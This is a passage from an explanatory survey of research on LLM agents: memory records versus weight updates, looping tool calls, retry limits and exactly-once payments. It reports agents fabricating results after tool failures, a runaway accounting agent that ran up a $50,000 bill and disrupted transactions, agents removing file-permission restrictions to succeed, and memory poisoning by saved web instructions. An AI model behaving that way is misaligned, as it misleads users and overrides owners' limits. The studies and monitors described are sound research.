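The service can also signal changes. Web servers already do this with an ETag, a version label that a browser can send back to check whether its saved copy is still current. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) proposes that servers attach a similar label, along with a caching hint, to each suggestion they give an agent for recovering from an error. The label has to be precise, because when one change caused the agent to discard everything it had stored about the same database table, first-try success on the unaffected rules fell to 0% for five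 of seven models.

A monitor can test the assumptions behind a stored skill without help from the service. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, which checks only the values a skill depends on, such as a required package version, and ignores those it merely mentions, such as a version number in a comment. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, while simpler checks of every value raised false alarms 40% of the time. With the best model, it found 76% of known changes.

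A model also repaired more of the outdated skills when it knew which assumption had failed. It fixed 78% in one round, compared with 10% when it knew only that the skill was outdated. In *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), agents had to find and remove outdated content from skills after a software release. Six leading agents scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that penalises both missed content and unnecessary deletions.

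However, when Xu and colleagues only warned the agent, by adding version numbers and an update notice, success with outdated experience rose just from 46% to 50%. Telling the agent in the request itself to read the documentation raised success to 99% when the documentation was complete, but success was only 25% when the documentation was incomplete.

Agents that had to read back the saved result after each write and correct any mismatch succeeded in 91% of tasks with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. They needed 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, compared with about three for agents whose experience was still valid. Having the service return the saved object after every write took fewer calls and raised success from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the reply showed the wrong result and the agent did not write again.

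## What reuse replaces and what it does not: memory compared with updating the weights

Suppose an agent has saved the note "set `unit` to major" and now converts every hotel bill correctly. The whole system, meaning the model, its harness and its stored records, has learned to use the currency tool, because it now succeeds at a task it used to get wrong. But the model itself has learned nothing, so if someone deletes the note, the agent will leave out `unit` again and get the same error as on its first attempt.

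A language model picks its next step from the probabilities *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(· | *c*), where *θ* is its weights and *c* is the text in its input. A stored record changes *c* in later tasks, while training changes *θ*. To find out where an improvement comes from, a researcher can remove the records and run the agent again, and any improvement that remains is in the weights.

### The same experience in the input, in the weights or in both

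Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, series of related tasks and varied where it kept its experience. There were 109 tasks in four environments:

- 22 reported problems to fix in xarray, a Python library
- 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld's simulated apps
- 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld's simulated laboratory
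- 44 faulty database queries to repair, from a benchmark called BIRD-Critic

The agent made 16 separate attempts at each task, and the researchers recorded how many succeeded before letting it learn from them. It then practised on the same task, but those attempts did not count towards the score. Each score therefore reflects what the agent had learned from earlier tasks. In Zep's tests, by contrast, most of the gain came from tasks that a stronger model had already solved.

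In one condition, the harness copied earlier attempts into the input, including the replies and the final result, up to a limit of 75,776 tokens. Of the four rules tested for choosing which attempts to keep, the best kept a single successful attempt per task and stopped adding more once the space was full.

In the other conditions, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. One training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage

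*A* = *r* − *r̄*

where *r* is its reward and *r̄* is the average reward of the 16 attempts. If four attempts earn a reward of 1 and twelve earn 0, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 fail with no reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The other method, SDPO, uses a copy of the model as a teacher. The copy also receives a successful attempt or, if there is none, the feedback on the failed attempt. Training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's.

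The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five task orders. The rows with stored attempts use the best rule for choosing them.

| What changed | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Databases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights (SDPO) | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights (GRPO) | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Stored attempts | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
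| Stored attempts and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Stored attempts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Stored attempts raised the average by 20.6 points, and GRPO raised it by 8.2. Using both gave the highest average, but it was only 2.2 points above stored attempts alone, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. Using both also lowered the AppWorld score. GRPO added more (6.3 points) under the weakest of the four rules, which also kept failed attempts.

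The set-up probably favoured stored attempts. An agent can use a stored attempt on the next task, but training changes a model gradually and no series had more than 44 tasks. On the database tasks, the longest series, GRPO alone did about as well as stored attempts alone. The AppWorld tasks also came from seven templates with three versions each, so 14 of the 21 tasks came after another version of the same task. A longer series might favour training because stored attempts fill up the model's input. On xarray, under the rules that also kept failures, the input for the last task had room for attempts from only three to six of the 21 earlier tasks.

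### Fewer lookups, but also fewer checks

With stored attempts in its input, the AppWorld agent almost stopped looking up API documentation, because the input included calls that had worked. Agents that had been trained but had no stored attempts in their input kept looking up the documentation about as often as before.

The agent with stored attempts also began to skip useful checks. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running any queries first. Adding GRPO restored many of these checks but not the unnecessary lookups.

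In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people and request payment from the other three. In one attempt, the agent using stored attempts requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted immediately. When also trained with GRPO, it calculated the correct share of $29.75, sent the requests and read them back before submitting. All 16 attempts with GRPO passed, compared with 10 without it.

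An agent that checks more does not always succeed more often. On one database task, the agent with stored attempts and GRPO ran a query first in all 16 attempts and passed two. With SDPO in place of GRPO, it never ran a query and passed six. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the extra checks caused the higher scores.

They also removed either the stored attempts or the GRPO-trained adapter from agents that had used both, then retested them on the tasks they had practised. In one comparison on xarray, the complete agent solved 43.8%, the adapter alone 32.1%, and the stored attempts alone 23.6%. On AppWorld, the adapter alone did worse than the original model, while the stored attempts alone kept most of the complete agent's performance, so most of what the agent had learned about calling APIs was in its stored attempts.

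### The argument that a stored record is only a memo

In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue that developers confuse keeping records with learning. They call an external record a memo and reserve "internalized memory" for a lasting change in the weights or another trained component. They compare the memo to a diary. Someone who has written down a lesson has to open the diary at the right moment, while someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere.

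They accept that external records were the right choice for products, but they object that an agent relying only on records starts each session with the same underlying competence, however many records it has. In their notation, *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> = *θ*<sub>0</sub>, meaning the weights after *t* sessions equal the original weights.

This is true by definition, but a defender of external memory can still ask why it matters if the notes are always available. Xu and colleagues answer with a theorem about tasks that combine familiar things in new ways.

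Suppose a field has *k* basic concepts and each task combines two of them, which gives *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible pairs. The agent has stored the correct answers for *n* pairs. The theorem assumes that on any other pair the model is right at most a fraction *a* of the time, even with stored examples in its input. Even if the agent always answers the stored pairs correctly, its overall accuracy is at most

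*n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*) × *a*

To reach an accuracy of 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the acceptable error rate, it must therefore store at least

*n* = *N* × (1 − *δ* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

pairs. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets half of the unfamiliar pairs right and the target is 90%, the agent has to store 3,960 of them. With 200 concepts it has to store 15,920, about four times as many.

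A learner that finds the underlying rule may need far fewer examples. If the rule belongs to a class of candidate rules with complexity *d*, and training can find one that fits, the number of examples it needs is at most of the order of

(*d* log(1/*δ*) + log(1/*β*)) / *δ*

where *β* is the acceptable chance that training fails. For a rule of fixed complexity, this number does not grow with the number of concepts.

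As an example, Xu and colleagues use a rule that multiplies two numbers, adds an unknown constant *c* and takes the remainder after division by a prime. Suppose the prime is 101 and the rule turns 7 and 9 into 80. Since 7 × 9 is 63, *c* must be 17. A learner that knows the form of the rule can then work out the result for any other pair.

### When the theorem applies

The algebra is correct, but the result depends heavily on *a*. In the example with 100 concepts and a 90% target, raising *a* from 50% to 80% cuts the required number of stored pairs from 3,960 to 2,475. Once *a* reaches 90%, the agent needs no stored pairs, and Xu and colleagues say that the theorem does not separate the two approaches in that case.

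This problem could affect their arithmetic example. An agent that knows the form of the rule and can run code could work out *c* from one stored example, save "*c* is 17" as a note and answer every pair correctly with its weights unchanged. Xu and colleagues state that frozen models do badly at such arithmetic when the prime is large, but they give no measurements.

The theorem also compares a real language model with an idealised learner that already knows the form of the rule and has to find only one number. Fine-tuning does not restrict a language model to a small class of rules in this way, so the model could need many more examples.

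For many API lessons, *a* should be high. The note that "major" gives whole euros also applies to dollars and pounds, so the agent does not need to store a conversion for every pair of currencies. The ToolExpNet study found that most pairs of tools are unrelated, so they probably need no special instructions for use together. The assumption is more plausible for inherently opaque tools such as search engines.

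The evidence Xu and colleagues cite is mixed. In one study, agents did better with reflections trained into their weights than with reflections kept in external storage, and the difference was larger on unfamiliar types of question. In other studies, retrieval worked better or there was little difference. Xu and colleagues have not run their own comparison on leading models with equal computing budgets.

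They say that an agent with fixed weights would refute their claim about performance in a given field if it consistently matched an updateable one on new combinations, with the same experience and resources. Mirtaheri and colleagues' results point in that direction, because their agent did better with stored attempts than with training on tasks it had not yet tried. But the researchers did not choose those tasks to combine concepts in new ways, and they did not give the methods equal computing budgets, so the results do not settle the question.

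### A robot arm with lessons in its weights or its input

Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, compared storing experience in memory with updating the weights, using a simulated robot arm. The task was to bring the arm within 5 cm of a cube. Tu pre-registered the study, recording the hypotheses and main tests before training any models.

The model Gemma-4-31B first did the task with access to lessons and camera images from its own earlier attempts. Tu then used the resulting trajectories to train adapters for the same model, some on the actions alone and others also on text that included the lessons. Each version made 100 attempts.

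| Training | Lessons available during the task | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 25 |
| Actions, reasoning and lessons | No | 26 |
| Actions and reasoning | No | 15 |
| Actions and reasoning | Yes | 49 |
| None | Yes | 48 |

Training on the lessons and reasoning changed the number of successes by one. Giving the model the lessons during the task, with the same weights, raised it by 34. That second comparison was not one of the registered tests, but the registered one, 49 against 26, also clearly favoured retrieval. With the lessons, the original model did almost as well as the trained one, so the training added no detectable benefit.

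The evidence against training is weaker than the evidence for retrieval. With only 100 attempts per version, even a ten-point gain would not have met the study's standard for significance. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that training puts the lessons into the weights, but did not claim that training cannot do so. The comparison was also uneven, because the retrieved lessons came with images and the training text contained only a summary. On a harder task, retrieval led by six points, which was not statistically significant.

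Tu suggests that training taught the models the average correction, while retrieval supplied the one that suited the situation. The trained models shifted their first target by a similar amount in most episodes, and the model with retrieved lessons varied its shift more. Similarly, a model trained to use APIs might learn that payment services often need a `unit`, but still need a record to set it to "major" for a particular service.

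### Learning from feedback in a simulated bank

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested stored rules on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. Agents without memory could already search about 700 policy documents, so the study measured what experience added to ordinary documentation.

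Each agent attempted every task four times, starting with an empty memory. After each attempt, it wrote a rule about what to do in a given situation. In one condition, it was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. The last column shows the results when each model read the rules that the other had written from corrections.

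| Model | No memory | Success or failure only | Corrections | Other model's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 10.3 | 17.0 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | not tested | 39.7 | 31.4 |

These gains required no training. The rules also worked across models. Mistral did better with Claude's rules than with its own, and even Claude gained from Mistral's. An adapter generally can't be moved between two such different models, because its weights fit only the model it was made for.

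One could object that the agent repeated the same tasks and was given the answers to those it had failed. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customers varied what they said and that the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. But their results also show that the rules helped little with other tasks. The agents tried every task once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round the memory contained rules from most of the other tasks, yet success in that round was about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule.

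The study therefore supports using stored rules for recurring requests, much as the AppWorld results for Zep do. Xu and colleagues' question about new combinations remains open.

External records are also easier to correct, though this matters partly because they are easy to corrupt. Xu and colleagues warn that an agent may save a malicious instruction from a web page and follow it in later sessions. If each of *m* interactions has an independent probability *p* of adding such a record, the probability of at least one is

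1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>

At *p* = 0.001, this reaches 63% after 1,000 interactions if nobody detects or deletes anything. A person who finds the record can delete it, but if developers have already trained the model on it, they may have to restore older weights.

### Forgetting after training

Training on a new task can damage what a model learned before, as the STE experiments showed with successive batches of tools. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (Bi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in agents by training Qwen3-8B on science tasks, then household tasks, then online shopping.

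The original model scored about 37.6 out of 100 on the science tasks, and training raised this to 54.0. The score fell to 22.2 after the household training and was 24.6 after the shopping training, both well below the original score. The paper's own system, HaMo, combines external memory with training that mixes in examples from earlier tasks, and its science score stayed at 52.4 from the first stage to the last.

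The model that forgot had neither memory nor earlier examples, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of the two protected HaMo from forgetting. In STE, rehearsal alone prevented much of the forgetting. In Bi and colleagues' study, external memory alone added less than one point on average when the agent worked through successive sets of science tasks. That memory contained outlines of strategies rather than complete attempts, which may explain why it helped so much less than in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study.

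Methods that don't update the weights can also perform worse on later tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods on a changing series of tasks and facts. Improving the prompt helped quickly at each stage, but performance then fell on future tasks. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a better-informed one, built up knowledge steadily but was poor at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best, though unreliable rewards could teach the model the wrong behavior.

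Leaving earlier interactions in the input worked better than dedicated memory systems in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which compared agents with accumulated experience to the same models without it. Agents often relied too heavily on what they had just observed or failed to reuse what they knew, and the memory systems did not fix either problem.

### ENGRAM: retiring a record once the model can do without it

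A developer who combines memory with training has to decide when the model no longer needs a record. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, make this decision separately for each skill. Their system works in four steps:

1. It collects the agent's own attempts and successful demonstrations by a stronger model.
2. It selects a skill for training if the agent already performs it fairly well or if there are enough demonstrations.
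3. It trains an adapter on the selected examples, setting some aside for a test.
4. It tests the trained model without the records against the original model with them.

The system retires a skill's records only if training included valid examples of that skill and the trained model passes two conditions. If *W* is its score without the records and *M* is the original model's score with them, the conditions are

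*W* − *M* ≥ *δ* and *W* > *α*

Here *δ* is the required difference, which may be slightly negative, and *α* is a minimum score that keeps the system from retiring records just because both models do badly.

Yang and colleagues tried this with 600 records covering five skills on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Three skills passed. A fourth did worse than the original model with records, and the fifth did better but stayed below the 50% minimum. The table compares this selection with other policies on new questions. It uses F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the correct answer.

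| Policy | Records the agent can still retrieve | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every record | 600 | 71.1 |
| Retire records after the test | 269 | 70.9 |
| Retire the same number at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Retire records straight after training | 13 | 66.8 |

The test let the system retire more than half of the records with almost no loss. Retiring them straight after training caused a loss of 4.3 points, so training a model on a record is not enough reason to remove it.

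Only the original model gets the records, so the test doesn't show whether a record would still help the trained model. A skill could pass even if the trained model would do better with the records. The small loss on HotpotQA suggests that this mattered little there, but on other benchmarks records remained useful after training. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the original model with records solved 82.1%, the trained model without them 85.1%, and the full system 90.3%.

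ENGRAM keeps the retired records in an archive, so it reduces retrieval but not storage. Deleting the records would not remove the lesson from the weights.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a simpler method that adapts both the prompt and the weights. The method averaged 49% to 51% over three successive tasks, higher than every version that used reinforcement learning alone, including one that rehearsed old examples. On one task, much of the benefit came from improving the prompt once at the start.

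### A call signature and a judgement about expenses

The lesson about the currency tool fits in one line, so a stored record suits it well. The model could also learn it through fine-tuning, as in STE, but would need more training whenever the service changed.

Now suppose the agent also has to decide which charges on a hotel bill the employer should pay. It may need to judge whether breakfast was part of the room rate, whether a cancelled flight made the second night necessary, or whether an unexplained "service" charge is large enough to ask the employee about. Written policy covers some of these questions, but a short note can't cover how to weigh every detail, and complete examples would soon fill the input.

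Training on many reviewed claims could improve this kind of judgement if the reviewers' decisions are reliable. Tu's results suggest that with too few examples, the model might learn only the average answer, such as approving most breakfasts. Training could also strengthen general habits, such as rereading a claim before submitting it or trying an unfamiliar tool before relying on it. The current meal allowance still belongs in a record, because the employer may change it next month.

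## Calls that keep failing: repeated attempts and invented results

In 2026, an accounting agent at a financial-services company made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up a cloud bill of about $50,000, although nobody had attacked it. Churchill (2026) reconstructs the sequence in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* and attributes the account to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. Pogorelec (2026) covered the same report for a security news site in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

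The company used the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and let it read and change its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value (the marker for a missing entry) and called a formatting tool to handle it. When the tool failed, the agent kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt set off more paid calls. The agent also disrupted live transactions before anyone noticed.

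These figures imply more than four calls a second, at roughly $3 each. An agent that waits for the model's decision before every call would rarely be that fast, so this one probably ran calls in parallel or made several per decision. The price per call mattered as much as the number of calls. Li and colleagues paid at most two cents a call in their study of API parameters, and at that price 15,000 calls would have cost $300.

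Churchill does not name the company or the model. He also does not make clear whether the agent repeated one call or varied it, which service charged the money, whether any ledger entries ended up wrong, or how the company stopped the agent. The case therefore shows what an unchecked loop can cost, but not exactly why this one continued.

### Why a model repeats a failed call

After a call fails, the model's next input is the previous input plus the failed call and the tool's reply. If the reply contains only "formatting failed", it does little to make a different call more likely.

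The record of a failed call can make a model more likely to repeat it, because language models tend to continue patterns in their input. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, cite an experiment with very small models in which such a record raised the probability of repeating the call from 6% to 54%. Adding a description of the failure removed 76% of that increase. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again led to the most repetition, presumably because the model then had the same input that had produced the call.

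A basic agent loop also puts no price on an attempt, since the model sees the tool's reply but not the bill. Suppose that half of all failures are temporary, that each retry of a temporary failure has an even chance of working, and that retries of permanent failures never work. After *n* failed retries, the chance that the problem is temporary is

1 / (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1)

and the next retry succeeds half that often. After three failed retries, the next one has a 1 in 18 chance, so paying $3 for it makes sense only if success is worth at least $54. After ten, success would have to be worth about $6,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a reasonable retry becomes a bad purchase.

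In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that weaker models frequently got stuck making redundant calls, while stronger ones often recovered from errors. Their environment has 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, and it returns a detailed error when a call fails. In one run, an agent requested a molecule's three-dimensional properties, received an error about a missing parameter, added `method` and got the result.

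Even GPT-5 solved only 41.3% of the 259 tasks, where solving a task meant answering all its sub-questions correctly. It solved 58.8% of tasks that needed at most three steps and 34.6% of those that needed eight or more. Shen and colleagues also measured efficiency by giving each solved task a score of

*L* / max(*P*, *L*)

where *L* is the length of an expert-checked solution and *P* is the length of the agent's. Unsolved tasks score zero. GPT-5 averaged 0.24 over all tasks, which works out at 0.58 over the tasks it solved. It therefore often took a much longer route than the reference, though some of the extra steps may have belonged to a valid alternative.

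Training examples can show a model how to recover from a failed call. Toolformer discarded failed calls, but Shen and colleagues kept some in their training examples, each followed by a corrected call to the same tool. Their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model gained 6.7 points. The examples also taught the model which tools depend on which, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the recoveries.

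### Retry, correct or stop

Whether an agent should persist depends on the error. Woo and colleagues sort errors into four kinds:

| Kind | Example | Right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | The service is unavailable (HTTP 503) | Repeat the call, if repeating it is safe |
| Fixable | A file edit fails because `old_string` is empty | Change the argument |
| Unrecoverable | Access requires a token the agent lacks (HTTP 403) | Stop and tell the user |
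| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the situation |

Agents can also give up too soon. When a temporary error came back as a tool's reply, which is the usual way, five of six open models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

Woo and colleagues tested whether the place where an error appears changes what the agent does next, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In some conditions, a note repeated the failed call and its error and added a sentence of guidance, for example that retrying the same call should succeed. The note either replaced the failed call or followed it in a new user message, with the same wording in both cases.

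Llama models did badly at stopping when the note replaced the failed call. Keeping the call and adding the note in a new user message avoided this problem. Averaged over the models, it did about as well on synthetic tasks as replacing the call, but it was not the best choice for every model.

The researchers then built the notes into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The gain came from both the guidance in the notes and where it was placed. The engine had to infer the kind of error from the wording of the error message, and a harness with access to the exact kind did better.

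The notes made no measurable difference on Kraishan's 24 tasks, which mix visible failures with wrong values returned without an error. A system that responds to errors cannot help with those wrong values.

### Invented results after a tool fails

An agent that stops calling a broken tool may still give the user an answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often that answer is false. The agents worked with real files, databases, a command line and a local web server on 30 tasks. In each faulted run, a program targeted one call with one of nine faults. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases had an even chance of clearing on each retry, and the other faults never cleared. Every task had another route to the correct answer.

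A separate model compared each final answer with the known result. It labeled an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. The table shows the percentage of the 2,100 runs that had each outcome.

| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |
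| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| All | 45.6 | 37.1 | 17.3 |

None of these models was among the strongest of late 2026. Still, Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated results more than three times as often, so a model's success rate is a poor predictor of how it fails.

The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When the tool returned only part of the data, agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied permission, they did so in 15.3% and failed honestly in 78.1%. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a revenue table, and the agent reported a total of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent had added up real figures correctly but presented the sum as the total for the whole table, so "fabricated" is a strong word for this error.

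A further experiment kept the tool and the timing the same and changed only the reply. Agents fabricated results in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it was an explicit message that the data were unavailable. This is good evidence that the content of the reply causes much of the fabrication.

In runs with lasting faults, Kaynar and colleagues found that agents tended to invent results after few failed attempts, rather than after many, when they were running out of steps. The table counts retries of the same visibly failing call.

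| Retries | Runs | Correct (%) | Honest failure (%) | Fabricated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 45.1 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0 | 69.0 | 11.9 |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9 | 82.2 | 7.0 |

One study concludes that fabrication usually begins when an agent accepts bad data the first time a tool returns it, which the study calls silent ingestion. When the tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

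The results show that long retry loops are not the main source of invented answers, but the table does not show that retrying makes agents more honest. Runs with partial data were the most prone to fabrication, and they fall into the top row because partial data never produce a visible failure. Among runs where the system denied access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% regardless of how often the agent retried.

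Reasoning before acting gave agents a chance to detect the problem. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. An instruction never to invent data lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not help with partial data, because the agent did not detect the gaps.

### Checking the answer against the tool outputs

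Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor that checks an agent's final answer. Ordinary code extracts the main values from the answer and flags it if none of them appears in any tool's output. For sums, averages and counts, the code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. A language model then checks only whether the agent answered the right question. The agent can revise a flagged answer once.

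An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the model's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones, so it did little better than guessing. A model cannot reliably judge this without the correct answer, but code can reliably check whether a number appears in a reply.

With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The checks may not account for all of the improvement, because the monitor also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, advise them after errors. This added 6.4 model calls to an average run of 11 steps. Haiku's share of correct answers, however, fell by 5.7 points.

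The monitor was weakest on partial data, where the full version lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1% and a version without the final language-model check did not lower it at all. The monitor ran only after an error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs. Even when it did act, it could not detect that a total of $32,000 was wrong, because the total matched the rows the agent had received. Catching that mistake would need outside information, such as the number of rows in the full table.

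### Limits on attempts and spending

Limiting the number of attempts stops an agent from endlessly retrying a call that can't succeed, but it also means abandoning some calls that have failed only temporarily. If each retry has a 50% chance of working, as with the temporary faults in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, one retry recovers half of the temporary failures, three recover 87.5% and five recover 97%. Woo and colleagues describe a plugin for Google's agent framework that allows three retries. Three quick retries would all fail during an hour-long outage, though, so longer waits between them would be better.

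The effect of the limit also depends on what counts as the same attempt. An agent can get round a limit on identical calls by changing an argument slightly each time, but a limit on all calls to a tool may stop useful probing. The agent with the currency tool needed three different calls to find the right `unit`, so a limit of two would have left it with 18000. A reasonable compromise is a low limit on identical calls and a higher one on all the calls in a task.

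An agent that stops at a refusal can also miss an effective fix. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek's success on tasks with a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This was harmless in a test environment, but a company may have restricted a file on purpose, in which case removing the restriction would be the wrong fix. It is better to accept the lower success rate unless the owner has authorised such changes.

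A spending limit can catch failures that an attempt limit misses, such as a long series of varied calls, but only if it acts in time. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud records a call in the activity log within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. The accounting agent spent its $50,000 in under an hour, so an alert based on billing data would have come too late. Even with an alert five minutes after the first call, the agent would already have spent about $4,000.

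Churchill therefore recommends checking a budget and a rate limit before each paid call. If the agent runs calls in parallel, the harness also has to set aside money for those in progress, or a hundred calls could each pass the check against the same remaining balance. A $100 budget would have stopped the accounting agent after about 30 calls. It would also stop a legitimate $120 job before it finished, perhaps with some ledger entries corrected and others not. In such cases, pausing for a person's approval does less harm than ending the job, provided someone is available to answer.

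Clearer errors avoid this trade-off when they help the agent choose a better call. In one experiment that Woo and colleagues cite, feedback that listed permitted alternatives raised the number of successful repairs from 14 to 36 out of 50. In another, on database queries, raw error messages worked about as well as more elaborate feedback. If an error wrongly labels a brief outage "permanent", the agent will stop too early. A limit is still needed because the agent may ignore even a clear error.

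None of these measures limits what each call can change. Churchill suggests letting an accounting agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would apply. That would slow down routine work, but a runaway loop could only waste money, not alter the ledger. A limit on attempts gives weaker protection, because a single retry can file a second expense claim if the first call already went through.

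## Retrying a call that may already have worked: the Limbo benchmark

Retrying a call that timed out can do more damage than retrying one that failed outright, which wastes time and money. After a timeout, the agent cannot tell whether the service did the work. Trying again could charge a customer twice, and giving up could mean the customer never pays. The aim is exactly-once execution, in which the required effect happens once and is not repeated.

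### One charge and three possible histories

Suppose an agent tries to charge a customer $120 for a subscription and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The request may never have reached the service. The service may have charged the card, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be pending, for example in a queue.

A careful agent first lists the customer's recent charges (a read-back) and retries only if it finds none. The table shows what this policy does in each of the three histories, using invented times.

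| Time | Request lost | Acknowledgement lost | Request still in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Request disappears | Service charges the card | Request waits in a queue |
| 30 s | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| 35 s | Read-back shows no charge | Read-back shows one charge | Read-back shows no charge |
| 40 s | Agent retries | Agent moves on | Agent retries |
| 90 s | One charge in total | One charge in total | Original goes through: two charges |

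The read-back in the last column was accurate at 35 seconds. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a query can report the current state correctly while an older request is still on its way. Some services also list new records only after a delay, so a charge that has gone through can be missing from the list.

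### Why checking alone cannot always work

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no better way of checking solves this problem in general. The proof concerns a write that takes effect every time the service receives it and accepts no idempotency key, so the service cannot recognise a repeat. The write times out at time *t*<sub>0</sub>. In one case the service never carries it out, and in another it does so after a further delay *δ*.

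Take any policy that decides only from what the agent can observe, and suppose that in the first world it always completes the task within a time *T*. The argument then has four steps:

1. In the first world, only a retry can complete the task, so the policy retries by *t*<sub>0</sub> + *T* at the latest.
2. If *δ* is longer than *T*, the original request in the second world has not yet gone through at that point, so every read-back up to the retry looks the same in both worlds.
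3. The policy sees the same evidence, so it also retries in the second world.
4. The original request goes through later, and the customer pays twice.

Li's own statement requires *δ* to exceed *T* plus the read-back's lag, which is slightly more than the argument needs.

There are two ways to avoid this problem. A policy can drop the assumption that it always completes the task, for instance by sometimes asking a person and leaving the task unfinished. Or the service can guarantee a maximum delay *Δ*. If its read-backs lag by *λ*, the agent can wait until *t*<sub>0</sub> + *Δ* + *λ* and then trust what it reads. With a two-minute maximum delay and a three-minute lag, that means waiting five minutes after each timeout. Li notes that few APIs document such a maximum.

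### Why reusing one key is enough

Li's second proposition is about writes that do accept a key. It assumes that the service carries out the write for each key at most once, returns the original outcome when the key is sent again, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then resend the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, at which point the write has taken effect exactly once. At most one copy of the request can take effect because they all share a key, including any still in flight, and the acknowledgement means that at least one did.

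Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an engineering post from the payments company Stripe, describes how the service handles a retried charge. If the first request never arrived, the key is new to the service, which processes the charge normally. If the first attempt stopped halfway, the service continues or safely restarts it. If the charge succeeded and only the reply was lost, the service sends the saved result again.

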